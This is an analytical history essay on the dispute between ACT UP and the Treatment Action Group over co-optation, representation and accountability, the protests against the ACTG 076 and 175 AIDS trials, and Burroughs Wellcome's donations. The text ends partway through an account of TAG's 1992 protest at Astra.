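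Toning down the rhetoric could have seriously weakened the activists. Tribes' *Acting Out* (2021) quotes Sarah Schulman's view that if anyone had expected ACT UP's members to be calm, reasonable and truthful at all times, "there is no way in hell that they could have won". But the men who joined TAG probably didn't tone it down completely. They were still chaining themselves to a drug company's trucks in January 1992. A year later TAG and ACT UP together threatened Hoffmann-La Roche with a boycott for holding back a promising drug, and told it there could be "no more polite dialogue". The members of the company's community advisory board resigned en masse.

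Those protests were against companies, so they do not fully answer a charge about Fauci's agency. A report that TAG presented in the summer of 1992 is better evidence. Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves had read every AIDS grant the NIH had funded, and they proposed putting all of the NIH's AIDS research, including that of Fauci's institute, under a stronger central office. Senator Ted Kennedy then wrote the proposal into legislation. The activists had perhaps become politer, but they were asking Congress to reduce Fauci's independence.

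### Lay experts and "lay lay" activists

Elbaz's distinction between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists, which Epstein adopted, helps to explain why the critics distrusted people who had not obviously sold out. Lay experts had no formal training but had learned enough science to argue with specialists. "Lay lay" activists had not learned that much, so they were laypeople relative to both the scientists and the movement's own experts.

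Activists had meant to prevent this gap. In *Scrapping Volunteer Model Meant Curtains for Activist Conscripts*, an article for TAG's newsletter, Barr recalls that T+D's members taught one another. A newcomer might become a "drug buddy", who followed the research on one drug and drew up a plan to speed it up or improve it. Members also held teach-ins and long meetings where they argued over each issue. But the reading kept growing, and it favoured people who had been to college and had free evenings. Newcomers also found it hard to catch up with people who had started two years earlier and were still learning.

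Ordinary members could therefore see that Harrington had dined with Hoth, but not whether this had improved any trial. Epstein also argues that expert culture changes the laypeople who engage with it, so an agency could change its critics without flattering them or offering them anything, because they had learned to think about the problem as researchers did.

ACT UP's argument over placebos shows how hard it is to tell co-optation from honest learning. Elbaz describes one camp that wanted to rehabilitate double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug. They had concluded that there was no other way to learn when a person with HIV should start AZT, how much to take or what to combine it with. The other camp held that once a drug was safe, the decision to take it belonged to patients and their doctors. The second camp might well have thought that the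 first had adopted researchers' values, but the first could reply that its questions mattered to people with HIV and that it knew of no other way to answer them.

In his London lecture, Harrington said that activists must "listen to the data" and change course when findings require it. That is a fair test if the activist can point to the findings and someone not on the committee would draw the same conclusion from them. A change of mind would be much more suspicious if the activist had begun associating with new people and there was no new evidence.

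### Whom the insiders represented

Most of the people officials listened to were educated white men, while the epidemic was increasingly affecting other groups. Black and Latino people made up 42 per cent of adults with AIDS in the United States but only 20 per cent of the people in ACTG trials, according to documents that Epstein cites. Drug injectors were 28 per cent of cases and 11 per cent of trial participants. Smith noted in *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis*, an article in the socialist magazine *Against the Current*, that by early 1993 two-thirds of cases in New York City were among people of colour. The critics argued that activists bargain hardest for what they need themselves, so an agency that consulted T+D was learning what one group of people affected by the epidemic wanted.

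In an interview with Ordower, in *ACT UP Was a Vanguard Organization*, Schulman traces this to a change in ACT UP's leadership. She recalls that its early leaders included old left-wingers such as Vito Russo, who wanted universal health care and went after corporations. After they died, a somewhat more conservative group, which she associates with Harvard, took their place. She says this group did better with companies and the government because they "were more similar to them". Some of them could get a meeting by phoning someone they knew from university, as Larry Kramer could with a man he had known at Yale. People without such contacts had to break into offices and shout.

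The critics' description leaves out a few people, including Iris Long, a retired chemist and straight woman whom Vice's *The Women Who Fought AIDS* credits with teaching ACT UP about drugs. But one woman with scientific training does little to rebut their complaint about who was missing.

A better reply is that insiders pushed to open trials to more people. Many trials automatically excluded anyone with abnormal liver tests, which shut out a large share of drug injectors and people with haemophilia. Jonathan Wadleigh, an activist with haemophilia who attended ACT UP's Boston meetings, fought to change this, as did Harrington. The ethicist Robert Levine told Epstein that he had not thought of the problem until Harrington explained it. Gay City News summarized the critics as saying that T+D was not fighting to broaden the population in trials, which is wrong as a general statement.

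But looser rules removed only one barrier. Five of the thirteen cities with the most AIDS cases had no ACTG trial unit. Some people could not pay the fare to a clinic or find child care, and many Black Americans distrusted medical research because of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men's syphilis untreated. Activists could not remove these obstacles by arguing with statisticians; they needed organisers whom local people already trusted, and T+D had few. Barr eventually conceded that his side's way of training activists had never brought in every community with HIV. He explained that research advocacy was "a luxurious area of activism" and that people in poorer communities often had to fight for housing and basic care first.

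Smith directs much of this criticism at both sides. She wrote that those who wanted to organise around women with AIDS were often unwilling to work with groups that served women of colour. ACT UP attacked some small organisations run by people of colour for accepting government money, and none of its organisers joined the 50,000 Haitians who marched across the Brooklyn Bridge against AIDS-phobic immigration rules. She says ACT UP's members were fighting for health care they had grown up believing was their right. Harrington, who disagreed with her about most things, made a similar point in London, tracing the movement partly to middle-class gay men's sense of entitlement.

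The complaint about representation is therefore largely true, but it also applies to most of ACT UP. T+D's men were unusual mainly because officials treated them as though they spoke for everyone.

### Who could overrule them

While T+D belonged to ACT UP, the Floor could in principle hold it to account, but after January 1992 nobody outside TAG could do the same to the new group. Epstein observes that the activists' articles in the gay press still brought information to the grass roots, but that the activists answered less and less to the wider movement.

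The Floor had always had less control than its rules suggested. Schulman tells Ordower that ACT UP's 1988 demonstration at the FDA began with Barr, who wanted meetings with the agency and could not get them. He thought a protest at FDA headquarters would work better than another march on the White House or the Capitol. He did not consider himself a persuasive speaker, so he took Gregg Bordowitz, a young and much-loved member, to lunch and encouraged him to propose it. The Floor agreed, and Barr told Schulman that the FDA took his call the day after the demonstration. Schulman had been in the room and had assumed the idea was Bordowitz's. She thinks the strategy was for the best at the time, but that things might have ended differently if the people outside the inner circle had known it existed.

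This story supports the critics' case more than anything that happened after the split, because it suggests that members were risking arrest partly to gain access for people who had not told them so. But the public demand was sincere, and the demonstrators got what they had marched for when the FDA adopted parallel track.

Barr replied that a participatory democracy of 900 people could not go on forever. He was right that it was exhausting, but this does not show that the only alternative was a body with no outside supervision. T+D's members could have proposed an elected treatment committee or a duty to report on meetings. No such proposal appears in the accounts, and it might have failed given how high tempers were in 1991.

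The people who stayed were also less accountable than the argument implies. Affinity groups planned illegal protests in private and never sought the Floor's approval, partly because members rightly suspected that the police had infiltrated the meetings. ACT UP defended them in court anyway. Smith complains that some activists used these groups to escape debate. During the campaign over the definition of AIDS, several members objected to a planned protest as racist, and its planners then split off and declared themselves an affinity group. Still, an affinity group usually risked only its own members' arrest, while a person on an ACTG committee was helping to decide which drugs thousands of strangers could try and so had a greater duty to explain himself to them.

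TAG was itself democratic at first. Barr describes weekly meetings on Tuesday nights, initially in Charlie Franchino's apartment on Downing Street, where members voted on priorities and mentored newcomers. As the work became more specialised, a few people were doing most of it and needed salaries. After what Barr calls a difficult and painful discussion, the members voted to hand control to a board and paid staff. Barr thinks this was essential, but he also says that meetings came to consist of reports, people stopped coming, and there was "increasing elitism" among the few whom TAG now paid to meet officials and companies. This is the most damaging testimony of elitism, since Barr was defending the decision and had no reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

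### Medicine and politics

By 1991, according to Elbaz, ACT UP had "treatment activists", who thought AIDS activism should be about the virus and the speed of research, and "social activists", who thought AIDS could not be separated from racism, sexism, homophobia and class. Wolfe's accusation that TAG had divided medicine from politics came from the social activists. The argument was that political decisions settle whom researchers study, what a drug costs and who has insurance, so if a group works on the drug and leaves those decisions alone, the benefits will go first to people who already have doctors. Elbaz heard Black members ask bluntly at meetings whether people of colour would be able to afford a cure if the "white boys" found one.

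The campaign over the definition of AIDS was the best argument for this view. It made many sick women eligible for disability benefits by changing official wording, without any new drug. Gotham Center's *The majority of people dying of AIDS were people of color* likewise credits women and people of colour with pushing ACT UP beyond drug development.

Harrington first answered the critics in a letter for ACT UP's fifth anniversary in 1992. He wrote that he had joined a movement to lengthen and save the lives of people with HIV, and that he might have put his energy elsewhere if he had known that some members preferred "vague aspirations towards impossible Utopias". He added that he did not want to leave a noble legacy on "a pile of our corpses" so that professional radicals could move on to the next issue.

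He developed the idea in a lecture, "From Therapeutic Utopianism to Pragmatic Praxis", at the "Acting on AIDS" conference at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London. He cites the ACTG 175 trial as one of the great discoveries of the decade, so the lecture dates from after September 1995, when researchers announced the trial's results. He probably gave it in 1996, since TAG introduced it as covering nearly ten years of activism.

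Harrington used the term "therapeutic utopianism" for a faith he had shared. In the late 1980s, he said, ACT UP's members believed that a cure was near and that they could make it appear by working hard enough. He compared the group to a religion, with Kramer as its prophet, arrest as baptism, and Kramer's motto, "drugs into bodies", as communion. Even enemies could be redeemed, and he recalled that Kramer had gone from calling Fauci a "murderer" to calling him a "hero". As the hope of a quick cure faded, some members turned to slower work on research. Harrington argued that this work needed allies among scientists, officials and journalists, and that activists had to be "strategically stubborn but tactically flexible". To support his case, he cited two trials that ACT UP members had tried to stop.

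The lecture explains well why people who had expected a cure by 1990 might want to read grant applications by 1992. It answers Wolfe much less well, because a person can give up on a quick cure and still think that insurance determines who lives. Harrington mentions the critics' concerns only in passing, in a list that begins with racism and ends with "the New World Order", which makes them sound sillier than they were.

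A stronger reply depends on timing. Until the mid-1990s, no treatment worked for long. *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, an essay in The Nation by a survivor with HIV, puts American deaths at close to 400,000 before effective drug combinations arrived around 1996. Insurance could not have given those people drugs that did not exist, so it was reasonable for some activists to work only on finding them. The argument is weaker after 1996, when good drugs existed but many people could not get them. Schulman faults ACT UP for not having done more on access by then. She also says nobody knows whether a united ACT UP could have contributed to a broader movement for universal health care.

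ACT UP's own rules also supported the treatment activists. The principle that protected needle exchange from members who disliked it should also have protected a committee that cared only about treatment drugs. To answer this, the social activists had to argue, as some did, that meetings with officials were not direct action, or that T+D's work was harming theirs.

Harrington concluded that ACT UP had "had its time" and that new formations must take its place. In POZ's *Alive and Kicking*, written as the group entered its eleventh year, ACT UP's defenders objected to such declarations that it was finished. They pointed to a picture *The New York Times* printed in October 1996 of ACT UP's political funeral in Washington, where a thousand people marched and activists threw the ashes of the dead over the White House fence.

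### Whether friendly meetings weakened protests

According to an essay in *Boston Review* about Schulman's history, the men of T+D sometimes held cordial meetings with officials on the same day that women from ACT UP were protesting against them. The essay, a passage of which is reprinted in the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *ACT-UP*, concludes that the meetings undercut the outsiders for the insiders' benefit. Protests work by making it hard for officials to ignore people. If an official can truthfully say that he is in regular contact with ACT UP, the protesters look like a quarrelsome fringe and he can put off responding to them. Schulman told Ordower that men were meeting with Fauci and with companies and "were not even talking about women", while women fought for two years to see Fauci and found the eventual meeting a disaster.

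T+D's defenders could point to the campaign over the price of AZT, in which meetings and protests had helped each other. The threat of protest got Peter Staley and Harrington a meeting with the manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome. Staley attributed their warm reception, which included a very nice lunch, to the company's "palpable fear" of a disruptive protest. When the talks got nowhere, the insiders joined the protesters, and activists got into the company's headquarters and later the New York Stock Exchange. Three days after the Stock Exchange protest, in September 1989, the company cut the price by 20 per cent.

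The men had access to Hoth and Fauci, but the accounts do not describe them refusing, or threatening to refuse, further meetings until the officials dealt with the women's demands. The proposed moratorium would have forced them to stop meeting with officials. The critics' complaint is therefore fair as a criticism of how the men used their access, but it does not show that access always weakens protest, since the same men had used both access and protest on AZT.

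It is harder to say how much the meetings harmed the women's campaign, because the essay gives no dates for the days when meetings and protests coincided. The women got their national conference in December 1990 and the new definition of AIDS in 1993, so Fauci's good relations with T+D may have helped the government hold out longer, but not indefinitely. Some of the women also had to use harsher tactics than the men. New Frame reports that Heidi Dorow and Tracy Morgan went as far as using handcuffs to get their message across. Whatever caused the delay, women who died before 1993 without an official diagnosis never received the benefits that came with one.

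Elbaz suggests another effect, which does not depend on anyone's bad faith. Once TAG's members had become part of the system, ACT UP was targeting other activists as well as the government and the companies. He thinks that having more enemies, less clearly defined, weakened the activist effort. But the two groups could still unite against a company, as they did a year after the split when they jointly threatened Hoffmann-La Roche.

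### The treatment of newcomers

Jason Heyman, an activist from San Francisco, went to a CCG meeting to raise alternative treatments. He told Epstein that a prominent treatment activist from the East Coast ordered him to leave the room. Heyman did not object in principle to activists working on the inside, but he was upset by how they behaved once they were there. "They were a wall", he said, between people like him and the establishment, and they took offence at the same rudeness they had once practised themselves.

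Epstein calls this "boundary work", a sociologists' term for deciding what counts as legitimate science. Researchers had done it to the activists in 1989, and now activists were doing it to one another. Fauci had vouched for Harrington and Eigo as people who understood the science, while the investigators' great fear was of an enthusiast for Peptide T. Every lay expert's standing depended partly on not resembling that person. An activist who let Heyman talk at length about unproven remedies might have found the virologists less attentive the next time he spoke about trial design. This is an inference, but it explains the behaviour better than plain arrogance does. It also shows formal co-optation at work, because other activists kept Heyman out without anyone at the NIH ordering it.

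The insiders could answer that the ACTG existed to test drugs, that it met only four times a year, and that its meetings would have settled nothing if they had tried to cover every topic. ACT UP members who supported alternative medicine, Heyman's topic, also lobbied the government separately, and Elbaz credits them with helping to bring about an Office of Alternative Medicine at the NIH in 1991.

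Heyman's story is one man's recollection, and he does not name the activist who sent him out, who may not have belonged to T+D or TAG. The broader complaint that newcomers found it hard to get in has firmer support. Barr says that after TAG changed its structure, chances to learn by volunteering became rare, and he closes his article by calling for formal training and money to bring in a more diverse group. Ten years after the split, he was also worried because the people who had taught themselves virology in the late 1980s were tired or dead, and too few others had learned it.

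## Were activists right to try to stop trials ACTG 076 and ACTG 175?

Harrington's most concrete evidence against the ACT UP factions he had left was their opposition to two federal trials. In his London lecture, he said they had interrupted conferences to protest ACTG 076, which tested whether AZT could keep a pregnant woman from passing HIV to her child, and ACTG 175, which compared AZT with other drugs and combinations. He said they proposed no improvements and only demanded "Stop 076!" and "Stop 175!" If they had succeeded, he argued, "two of the most dramatic discoveries of the 1990s would never have occurred."

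He was largely right about the harm that stopping 076 would have done, but his claim is much weaker for 175. The success of 076 also does not answer many of the women's objections, because the trial measured infection in babies and those objections were mainly about mothers.

### How ACTG 076 worked

In 1989 about a quarter of babies born to women with HIV were infected, and a quarter of the infected babies died of it by age two, according to the review *Prevention of the Vertical Transmission of HIV*. About 7,000 babies a year were born to infected mothers in the United States, and 1,000 to 2,000 of them had the virus.

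ACTG 076 admitted women who were 14 to 34 weeks pregnant, had more than 200 T cells per cubic millimetre of blood and had taken no antiviral drugs during the pregnancy. A woman could join only if her own doctor saw no medical reason for her to start treatment. The trial was double-blind, and investigators randomly assigned the women to AZT or a placebo.

The women on AZT took 100 milligrams by mouth five times a day for the rest of the pregnancy. During labour they received it through a drip, at 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight over the first hour and 1 milligram per kilogram per hour after that until delivery. The baby then took AZT syrup every six hours for six weeks. Laboratories tested the babies' blood for live virus at birth and at 12, 24 and 78 weeks, and the investigators counted a baby as infected after a single positive result. The trial opened in April 1991 with French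 research agencies as partners. By 20 December 1993, the cut-off for the first analysis, 477 women had enrolled.

### The objections

Epstein describes only one of the Women's Caucus's reasons for calling the trial "bad science" and "unethical": researchers seemed to be putting fetuses ahead of adult women. Women activists complained that people in AIDS medicine saw women only as "vectors" who might infect men or babies, or as "vessels" carrying fetuses that needed protection. The trial could easily look like an example of this, because researchers had kept women who might become pregnant out of most drug trials and were now recruiting pregnant women for a study whose main outcome was the child's health.

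Epstein says there were other objections but doesn't list them. The design raised several questions about the women's interests, including about their own treatment. Women given AZT stopped receiving it when they gave birth, and women in the placebo group never received any. In 1989 an earlier trial, ACTG 019, found that AZT delayed AIDS in some people with no symptoms and fewer than 500 T cells, and US health agencies then endorsed it for such people. A woman with 300 T cells could therefore join 076 and take a placebo during her pregnancy when American guidance favoured AZT. The investigators had a reasonable defence, because it was uncertain whether early treatment helped. British and French researchers thought the 019 evidence so incomplete that they continued their own placebo trial, Concorde, until 1993.

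AZT was also toxic. About three in four babies would have escaped infection without it, but nobody could tell in advance which ones, so most of the babies in the AZT group were exposed to the drug with nothing to gain.

Drug resistance was a more serious worry for the mothers. AZT was still the only licensed HIV antiviral when the trial opened, and HIV mutates to resist it. American and European researchers wanted to know whether early use would use up the drug's limited benefit. If a woman took AZT for up to six months before she needed it, it might help her less when she became ill.

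These risks made consent harder, since a pregnant woman had to weigh an uncertain risk to herself against a possible benefit to her child, and she might find it hard to refuse. Rebecca Smith of ACT UP had already helped produce a booklet, *Deciding to Enter an AIDS/HIV Drug Trial*, with a long checklist of questions to consider before joining. A booklet could help a woman understand the terms of a trial, but she would still have to accept or refuse them as they stood.

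### The accusation of racism

According to Epstein, members of the Women's Caucus, most of them white, attacked the planned trial at an ACTG committee meeting, which ended in chaos. Several African-American women who were helping to run the study denounced the activists. Some Black and Latino members of the Community Constituency Group then called ACT UP "racist".

Most American women with AIDS were Black or Latina, so a group of mostly white activists was trying to close a trial that women of colour might want to join. The trial offered their babies a 50 percent chance of receiving a drug that might protect them. It enrolled 477 women, which is evidence that some wanted that chance, although people who doubted that the women could consent freely would give this less weight.

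The women who defended the study also had a professional interest in it, and neither they nor the Caucus could speak for every woman with HIV. The accusation of racism has little bearing on whether the Caucus was right about resistance or the mothers' treatment. It is a better argument against the demand to stop the trial, because stopping it would have made the decision for everyone.

### Whether the protest changed the trial

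The protest in Washington took place in March 1991, and enrolment in ACTG 076 began the next month. The trial still had a placebo group, still stopped the mother's AZT at delivery and still used the child's infection as its main outcome. If the protest led to any changes, they must have been small, and Epstein's account of the clash mentions none.

In 1994 the Centers for Disease Control reported that researchers were following both mothers and infants to look for late side effects, a provision the women would presumably have welcomed. Nothing in the report connects this to the protest, and researchers might well have done the same without it.

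### What the trial found

On 21 February 1994 the National Institutes of Health announced that AZT had cut transmission by about two-thirds. The full results appeared that November in *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1* (1994).

| | AZT | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Births with known infection status | 180 | 183 |
| Infected infants | 13 | 40 |
| Estimated share infected by 18 months | 8.3% | 25.5% |

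The estimated shares are slightly higher than the raw counts because they allow for babies whom researchers had not yet followed for the full 18 months. The difference between the two groups is 17.2 percentage points, or 172 infections averted per 1,000 births, so treating about six women and their babies prevented one infection. Because the trial was fairly small, the published margins of error range from roughly 90 to 255 infections averted per 1,000. In a later analysis, the rates were 7.6 and 22.6 per cent, which gives 150 infections averted per 1,000.

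Even the low end of this range is a large effect. An independent monitoring board recommended ending enrolment, and NIAID offered AZT to women in the placebo group who were still pregnant and to babies in that group under six weeks old. A later review, *Prevention of mother–child transmission of HIV*, calls the finding unexpected and the first stunning success of antiviral treatment for HIV, at a time when the drugs had done little for adults.

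If the protesters had stopped the trial in 1991, another team would probably have tested the idea eventually, so Harrington's "never" is too strong. But a delay of even two or three years could have meant hundreds more infected children. Treating every infected pregnant woman in the country would have prevented roughly 700 to 1,300 infections a year if the treatment had worked equally well for all of them. The real number would have been lower because many women did not know they had HIV.

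### Which objections survived the result

The results of ACTG 076 showed that the fear of serious short-term toxicity was unfounded. Babies who received AZT had slightly less haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, but the difference had disappeared by 12 weeks. Mothers in the two groups reported side effects at similar rates. The trial also answered its main question clearly, so "bad science" was a poor description of it.

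ACTG 076 left other questions open, as government scientists acknowledged in CDC's *Zidovudine for the Prevention of HIV Transmission from Mother to Infant* (zidovudine is another name for AZT). The trial had not tested the drug in women with 200 T cells or fewer, or in women who had taken AZT for a long time and might carry resistant virus. It could not show which of the three stages of treatment had reduced transmission. It had not yet provided any information on long-term effects on mothers or children, including children who would not have been infected even without treatment. A woman therefore could not know from the 1994 findings whether a few months of AZT would harm her own later treatment.

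Two other trials offer indirect evidence on that question. ACTG 175 later showed that AZT alone was the worst of four treatments for adults with 200 to 500 T cells, so the women on placebo in 076 may not have missed much. Another federal trial, CPCRA 007, studied sicker patients and found that adding a second drug gave no extra benefit to those who had already taken AZT for more than 12 months. This supports the worry that early AZT could make later treatment less effective, though the women in 076 took it for at most about half that time.

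After the 076 trial, consent became a problem in ordinary medicine too. POZ's *Expecting the Worst* gives the 076 finding as one of two main reasons legislators had revived proposals for mandatory HIV testing. Some wanted testing added to routine prenatal blood work, and others wanted officials to tell mothers the results of anonymous tests on newborns. An effective treatment made testing more useful to women, but it also gave governments a stronger argument for testing them without their consent.

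The mothers' treatment became an issue again in trials abroad. The 076 regimen cost about $800 per patient, and Rodriguez's *Pregnant Women, HIV, and Clinical Research to Prevent Perinatal Transmission* (2022) describes how the United States became the main funder of studies looking for something cheaper in poorer countries. Several of these studies used placebos. In its *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials*, the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen told the US health secretary that as many as 1,002 newborns would die unnecessarily in nine such experiments. Public Citizen could call the placebos unethical on these grounds only because 076, which the Women's Caucus had tried to stop, had proved that AZT worked.

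But Public Citizen also raised two of the worries that the design of 076 had prompted. Its researcher Peter Lurie objected that women in the foreign trials would receive no treatment after delivery, and that stopping and starting drugs could produce resistant strains. Later studies partly bore out the concern about resistance. They found that a single dose of another drug, nevirapine, protected many babies, but raised concerns about resistant virus in babies infected despite preventive treatment, as described in *Novel Approaches to Postnatal Prophylaxis to Eliminate Vertical Transmission of HIV*.

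Doctors in rich countries now give combination treatment to all pregnant women with HIV. According to *HIV treatment for prevention*, the drugs protect the baby mainly by reducing the amount of virus in the mother, and transmission has fallen below 1 per cent. Treating the mother properly turned out to be the best way to protect the child. These drugs did not exist in 1991, but their success suggests that the women were right to resist a choice between the mother's health and the child's.

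### ACTG 175

ACTG 175 had no placebo group. It began in December 1991, about a month before the split, and enrolled 2,467 adults with between 200 and 500 T cells, most of whom had no symptoms. More than half had already taken antiviral drugs. Investigators randomly assigned them to AZT alone, ddI alone, AZT with ddI, or AZT with ddC, and followed them for a median of 143 weeks, recording who lost half of their T cells, developed AIDS or died.

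Harrington's lecture gives the ACTG 175 protesters' slogan but not their reasons. Their protest also seems to have had less lasting effect on the movement than the one against ACTG 076, since the ACT UP Oral History Project's list of interview subjects has a heading for 076 but none for 175.

One likely objection is that ACTG 175 was a huge investment in AZT and its close relatives. Harrington himself had complained in 1990 that the ACTG was spending too much on giant trials of these drugs. TAG also distrusted the trial, and a month before the results came out, its newsletter predicted that the investigators would feel more or less forced to recommend combination treatment whatever they found.

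Treatment Action Group's *Despite Pressure to Crown Combo King* called the ACTG 175 investigators' September 1995 presentation fair and balanced. ddI alone, AZT with ddI and AZT with ddC all beat AZT alone on the combined measure. When the investigators counted only AIDS and death, the two treatments that included ddI were still better, but AZT with ddC helped only people who had not taken antiviral drugs before. Over nearly three years, about 9 per cent of the patients on AZT alone died, against 5 per cent of those on the treatments that included ddI.

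In ACTG 175, ddI alone did about as well as AZT with ddI, though the trial is often remembered as a victory for combination treatment. Patients who started with a combination fared no better than those who switched to one after their T cells had fallen by half. The investigators therefore declined to claim that combinations were better than single drugs in general. Harrington could fairly call the result a major discovery, since NIAID's *ACTG 175, CPCRA 007 Trial Results Published* (1996) describes it as the first conclusive evidence that antiviral treatment could reduce deaths among people without symptoms at this stage.

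Stopping ACTG 175 would have done less harm than stopping 076, because other researchers were already working on much the same question. Eight days after the American results, investigators in Delta, a European and Australian trial with 3,214 patients, announced that both combinations had beaten AZT alone. Among patients who had not taken AZT before, 17 per cent died on AZT alone, 10 per cent on AZT with ddI and 12 per cent on AZT with ddC. Even without 175, American doctors would therefore have learned in the same month that AZT alone was inferior. But Delta had no group taking ddI alone, so only 175 could show how well that drug worked by itself.

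The findings about particular drugs were also soon superseded. By October 1996 Fauci was pointing to more impressive results from combinations that included protease inhibitors, a new class of drug. Another finding from ACTG 175 probably remained useful for longer. Patients whose treatment reduced the amount of HIV in their blood were less likely to develop AIDS or die, which gave researchers a reason to judge later drugs by that measure.

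TAG's own assessment of the trial gives some support to the suspected objection about cost. TAG said the trial had "sorely taxed" the ACTG, which could no longer run studies of this size alone because its methods were too expensive. It wanted community clinics to do more of the work. That would have been a good reason to redesign the trial in 1991, but not to cancel it.

### What the two cases show about disengaging

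Harrington's evidence concerns attempts to stop trials, but his argument is also about factions that wanted to stop attending meetings. A six-month moratorium on meetings with officials would not have stopped either trial, since the investigators designed and ran them. It would have prevented T+D's members from adding to the designs during those months, but the histories of the two trials do not show how much they might have added.

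There is good evidence from other trials that engagement could improve research. Susan Ellenberg, the chief biostatistician for the ACTG at Fauci's institute, read ACT UP's research agenda in Montréal in 1989, "scribbling madly in the margins". She disagreed with much of it but found parts very sensible, and she later invited ACT UP and other community groups to join her statisticians' working group. The activists brought useful information, such as Jim Eigo's report that one New York site had screened 150 people for a ddI trial and found only three who met its entry rules.

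A similar approach could have met some of the objections to 076 without weakening the science. The investigators could have offered every mother treatment after delivery. This would not have affected the comparison between the babies, because doctors in the United States advised infected women not to breastfeed. They could also have made the mothers' later health a main outcome. But they could not have given every woman AZT during pregnancy, because that would have left no untreated group for comparison. Stopping the trial would have gone far beyond what most of the objections required.

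Harrington blamed the protesters for not proposing such changes. But the Women's Caucus had struggled even to get a meeting with the officials in charge, so its members had less reason than T+D to expect officials to adopt their proposals. "Stop 076!" may also have been partly a bargaining position. Protesters often ask for more than they expect to get, and T+D had itself used protests to open negotiations.

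T+D's own kind of activism could also interfere with research. Martin Hirsch, a member of the ACTG's executive committee, said there had been no choice but to end the placebo group in ACTG 019 once the early results were in, and that activists would have "strung up" the committee's members if they had continued it. He probably meant that the results alone justified stopping, but the anger of people who wanted AZT at once made it harder to continue the placebo group. Concorde's investigators, who faced less of that pressure, kept their trial going.

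Opposing 076 was a mistake, though it looks worse in hindsight than it did in 1991. AZT had disappointed many patients, and nobody knew how well it would protect babies. But that uncertainty was a reason to run the trial, and the Caucus would have needed very strong grounds to deny other women the choice to join.

Both trials went ahead, so they cannot show how much harm a successful blockade would have done, or whether officials would have offered the women a better protocol to avoid one. They also reveal little about how a movement that refused all contact with researchers would have fared, because the women who wanted 076 stopped said so at an ACTG committee meeting, and T+D attended such meetings throughout.

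## Did drug-company money change what TAG did?

In June 1992 Peter Staley appeared at a press conference with executives of Burroughs Wellcome, the maker of AZT, and thanked them for a $1 million gift to AIDS research. Three years earlier he had barricaded himself inside the company's headquarters to protest the drug's price. He had since left ACT UP for TAG, so people who suspected the new group of serving the drug industry could now cite his appearance as evidence.

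The obvious place to look for signs that the industry had captured TAG is the group's behaviour towards drug companies. Protest against a company that was giving TAG money would be stronger evidence against capture than protest against one that gave it nothing, because TAG would have had income to lose. Money could also have changed which problems TAG chose to work on, which a list of its protests would not show.

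### The Burroughs Wellcome gifts

Burroughs gave money to several treatment groups around this time. Epstein reports that Project Inform, in San Francisco, received $150,000 in 1992 to upgrade its computers. He also reports small donations to TAG and ACT UP/Golden Gate but gives no amounts. The $1 million that TAG brokered went to the American Foundation for AIDS Research (AmFAR).

AmFAR used the money for trials run by ordinary doctors, which were open to many patients who did not qualify for university trials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AZT Maker Gives $1 Million to Research* (1992), the network of doctors included 1,500 physicians who cared for about 155,000 people with HIV. AmFAR had given the network $2.2 million in grants the year before, and the company's $1 million added nearly half that amount. The gift was meant to start a larger campaign, which had asked 50 companies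 for a total of $5 million.

The newspaper credits this campaign to ACT UP and calls Staley one of its leaders, although TAG had split off five months earlier. The campaign may have begun before the split and continued after it. ACT UP's debate in February over whether Staley was colluding with drug companies was about his requests for this money. He was the driving force behind the campaign, whichever group ran it. He also sat on AmFAR's board, so he was raising money for an organisation he helped to govern.

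In his defence, Staley said people were dying and the federal research effort was not working. He told one interviewer he would "take money from the devil" to save his own life and his friends' lives. He also warned other companies not to take comfort from the truce, because activists would keep raising complaints with the industry.

A small faction in ACT UP opposed the joint press conference because it thought Burroughs was buying good publicity. The company had sold $182 million of AZT in the first half of its financial year, so the gift was worth about one day's sales. In return, its vice president for public affairs could stand beside a famous opponent and say that ACT UP's goals were not so different from the company's own. Despite the gift, ACT UP was still pressing Burroughs to charge less for acyclovir, a herpes drug that many people with AIDS needed.

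The angriest attacks came from people who thought AZT was useless or poisonous. A leaflet that circulated in San Francisco over the name "ACT UP/Underground" called Project Inform's grant a "blood payment" and accused the group of selling its community into "nucleoside slavery", a reference to AZT's drug class. Project Inform had been recommending early use of AZT since 1989, three years before the grant, which counts against that charge. Burroughs may well have chosen to support a group that already agreed with it. The money would then have given the group more influence without changing its views, which is a real effect but different from capture.

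### Where TAG disagreed with its donor

The best evidence that Burroughs did not capture TAG is the group's position on when people should start treatment. The company had a large financial stake in the American advice to start AZT before symptoms appeared. After results from the Concorde trial showed in April 1993 that starting AZT early did not help people live longer, the stock value of Burroughs's parent company, Wellcome PLC, fell by more than $500 million within days.

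Project Inform quickly attacked the trial's methods. Mark Harrington took the opposite side. At the international AIDS conference in Yokohama in August 1994, he debated the researcher Joep Lange and compared early treatment to "burning your last candle at noon", according to *TAG at Ten*, Treatment Action Group's chronology of its first decade. He kept this view after much better drugs arrived. In 1997 he complained to Anthony Fauci about draft federal guidelines that he thought recommended triple therapy for nearly everyone. In 2000 he co-wrote an article in *The Lancet* titled "Hit HIV-1 hard, but only when necessary".

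Every company with an HIV drug stood to gain if patients started sooner and took it for longer, so Harrington's advice would have cost the industry sales for years. That makes it stronger evidence of TAG's independence than most of its protests, which each embarrassed one company for a week. But Burroughs's donation to TAG was small, and treatment groups on the East Coast had distrusted AZT before the company gave them anything. TAG's position therefore shows only that a small gift did not change a settled opinion, and a large gift to a group that had not made up its mind might have had more effect.

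TAG also attacked the industry in print. Three weeks after Staley's press conference, it warned in a report on federal AIDS research that activists' victories could become "mere stratagems for craven pharmaceutical companies". TAG feared that faster approval would merely help companies sell more drugs of the same type as AZT.

### Astra and Hoffmann-La Roche

TAG held its first protest on 27 January 1992 at Astra Pharmaceuticals in Westborough, Massachusetts, where eight members chained themselves to trucks over the price of foscarnet. The drug treats cytomegalovirus, an infection that can blind people with AIDS. *60 Minutes* covered the protest and interviewed Staley. In their thirty-year retrospective, Walsh and Harrington write that the group first targeted companies whose prices put drugs out of reach.

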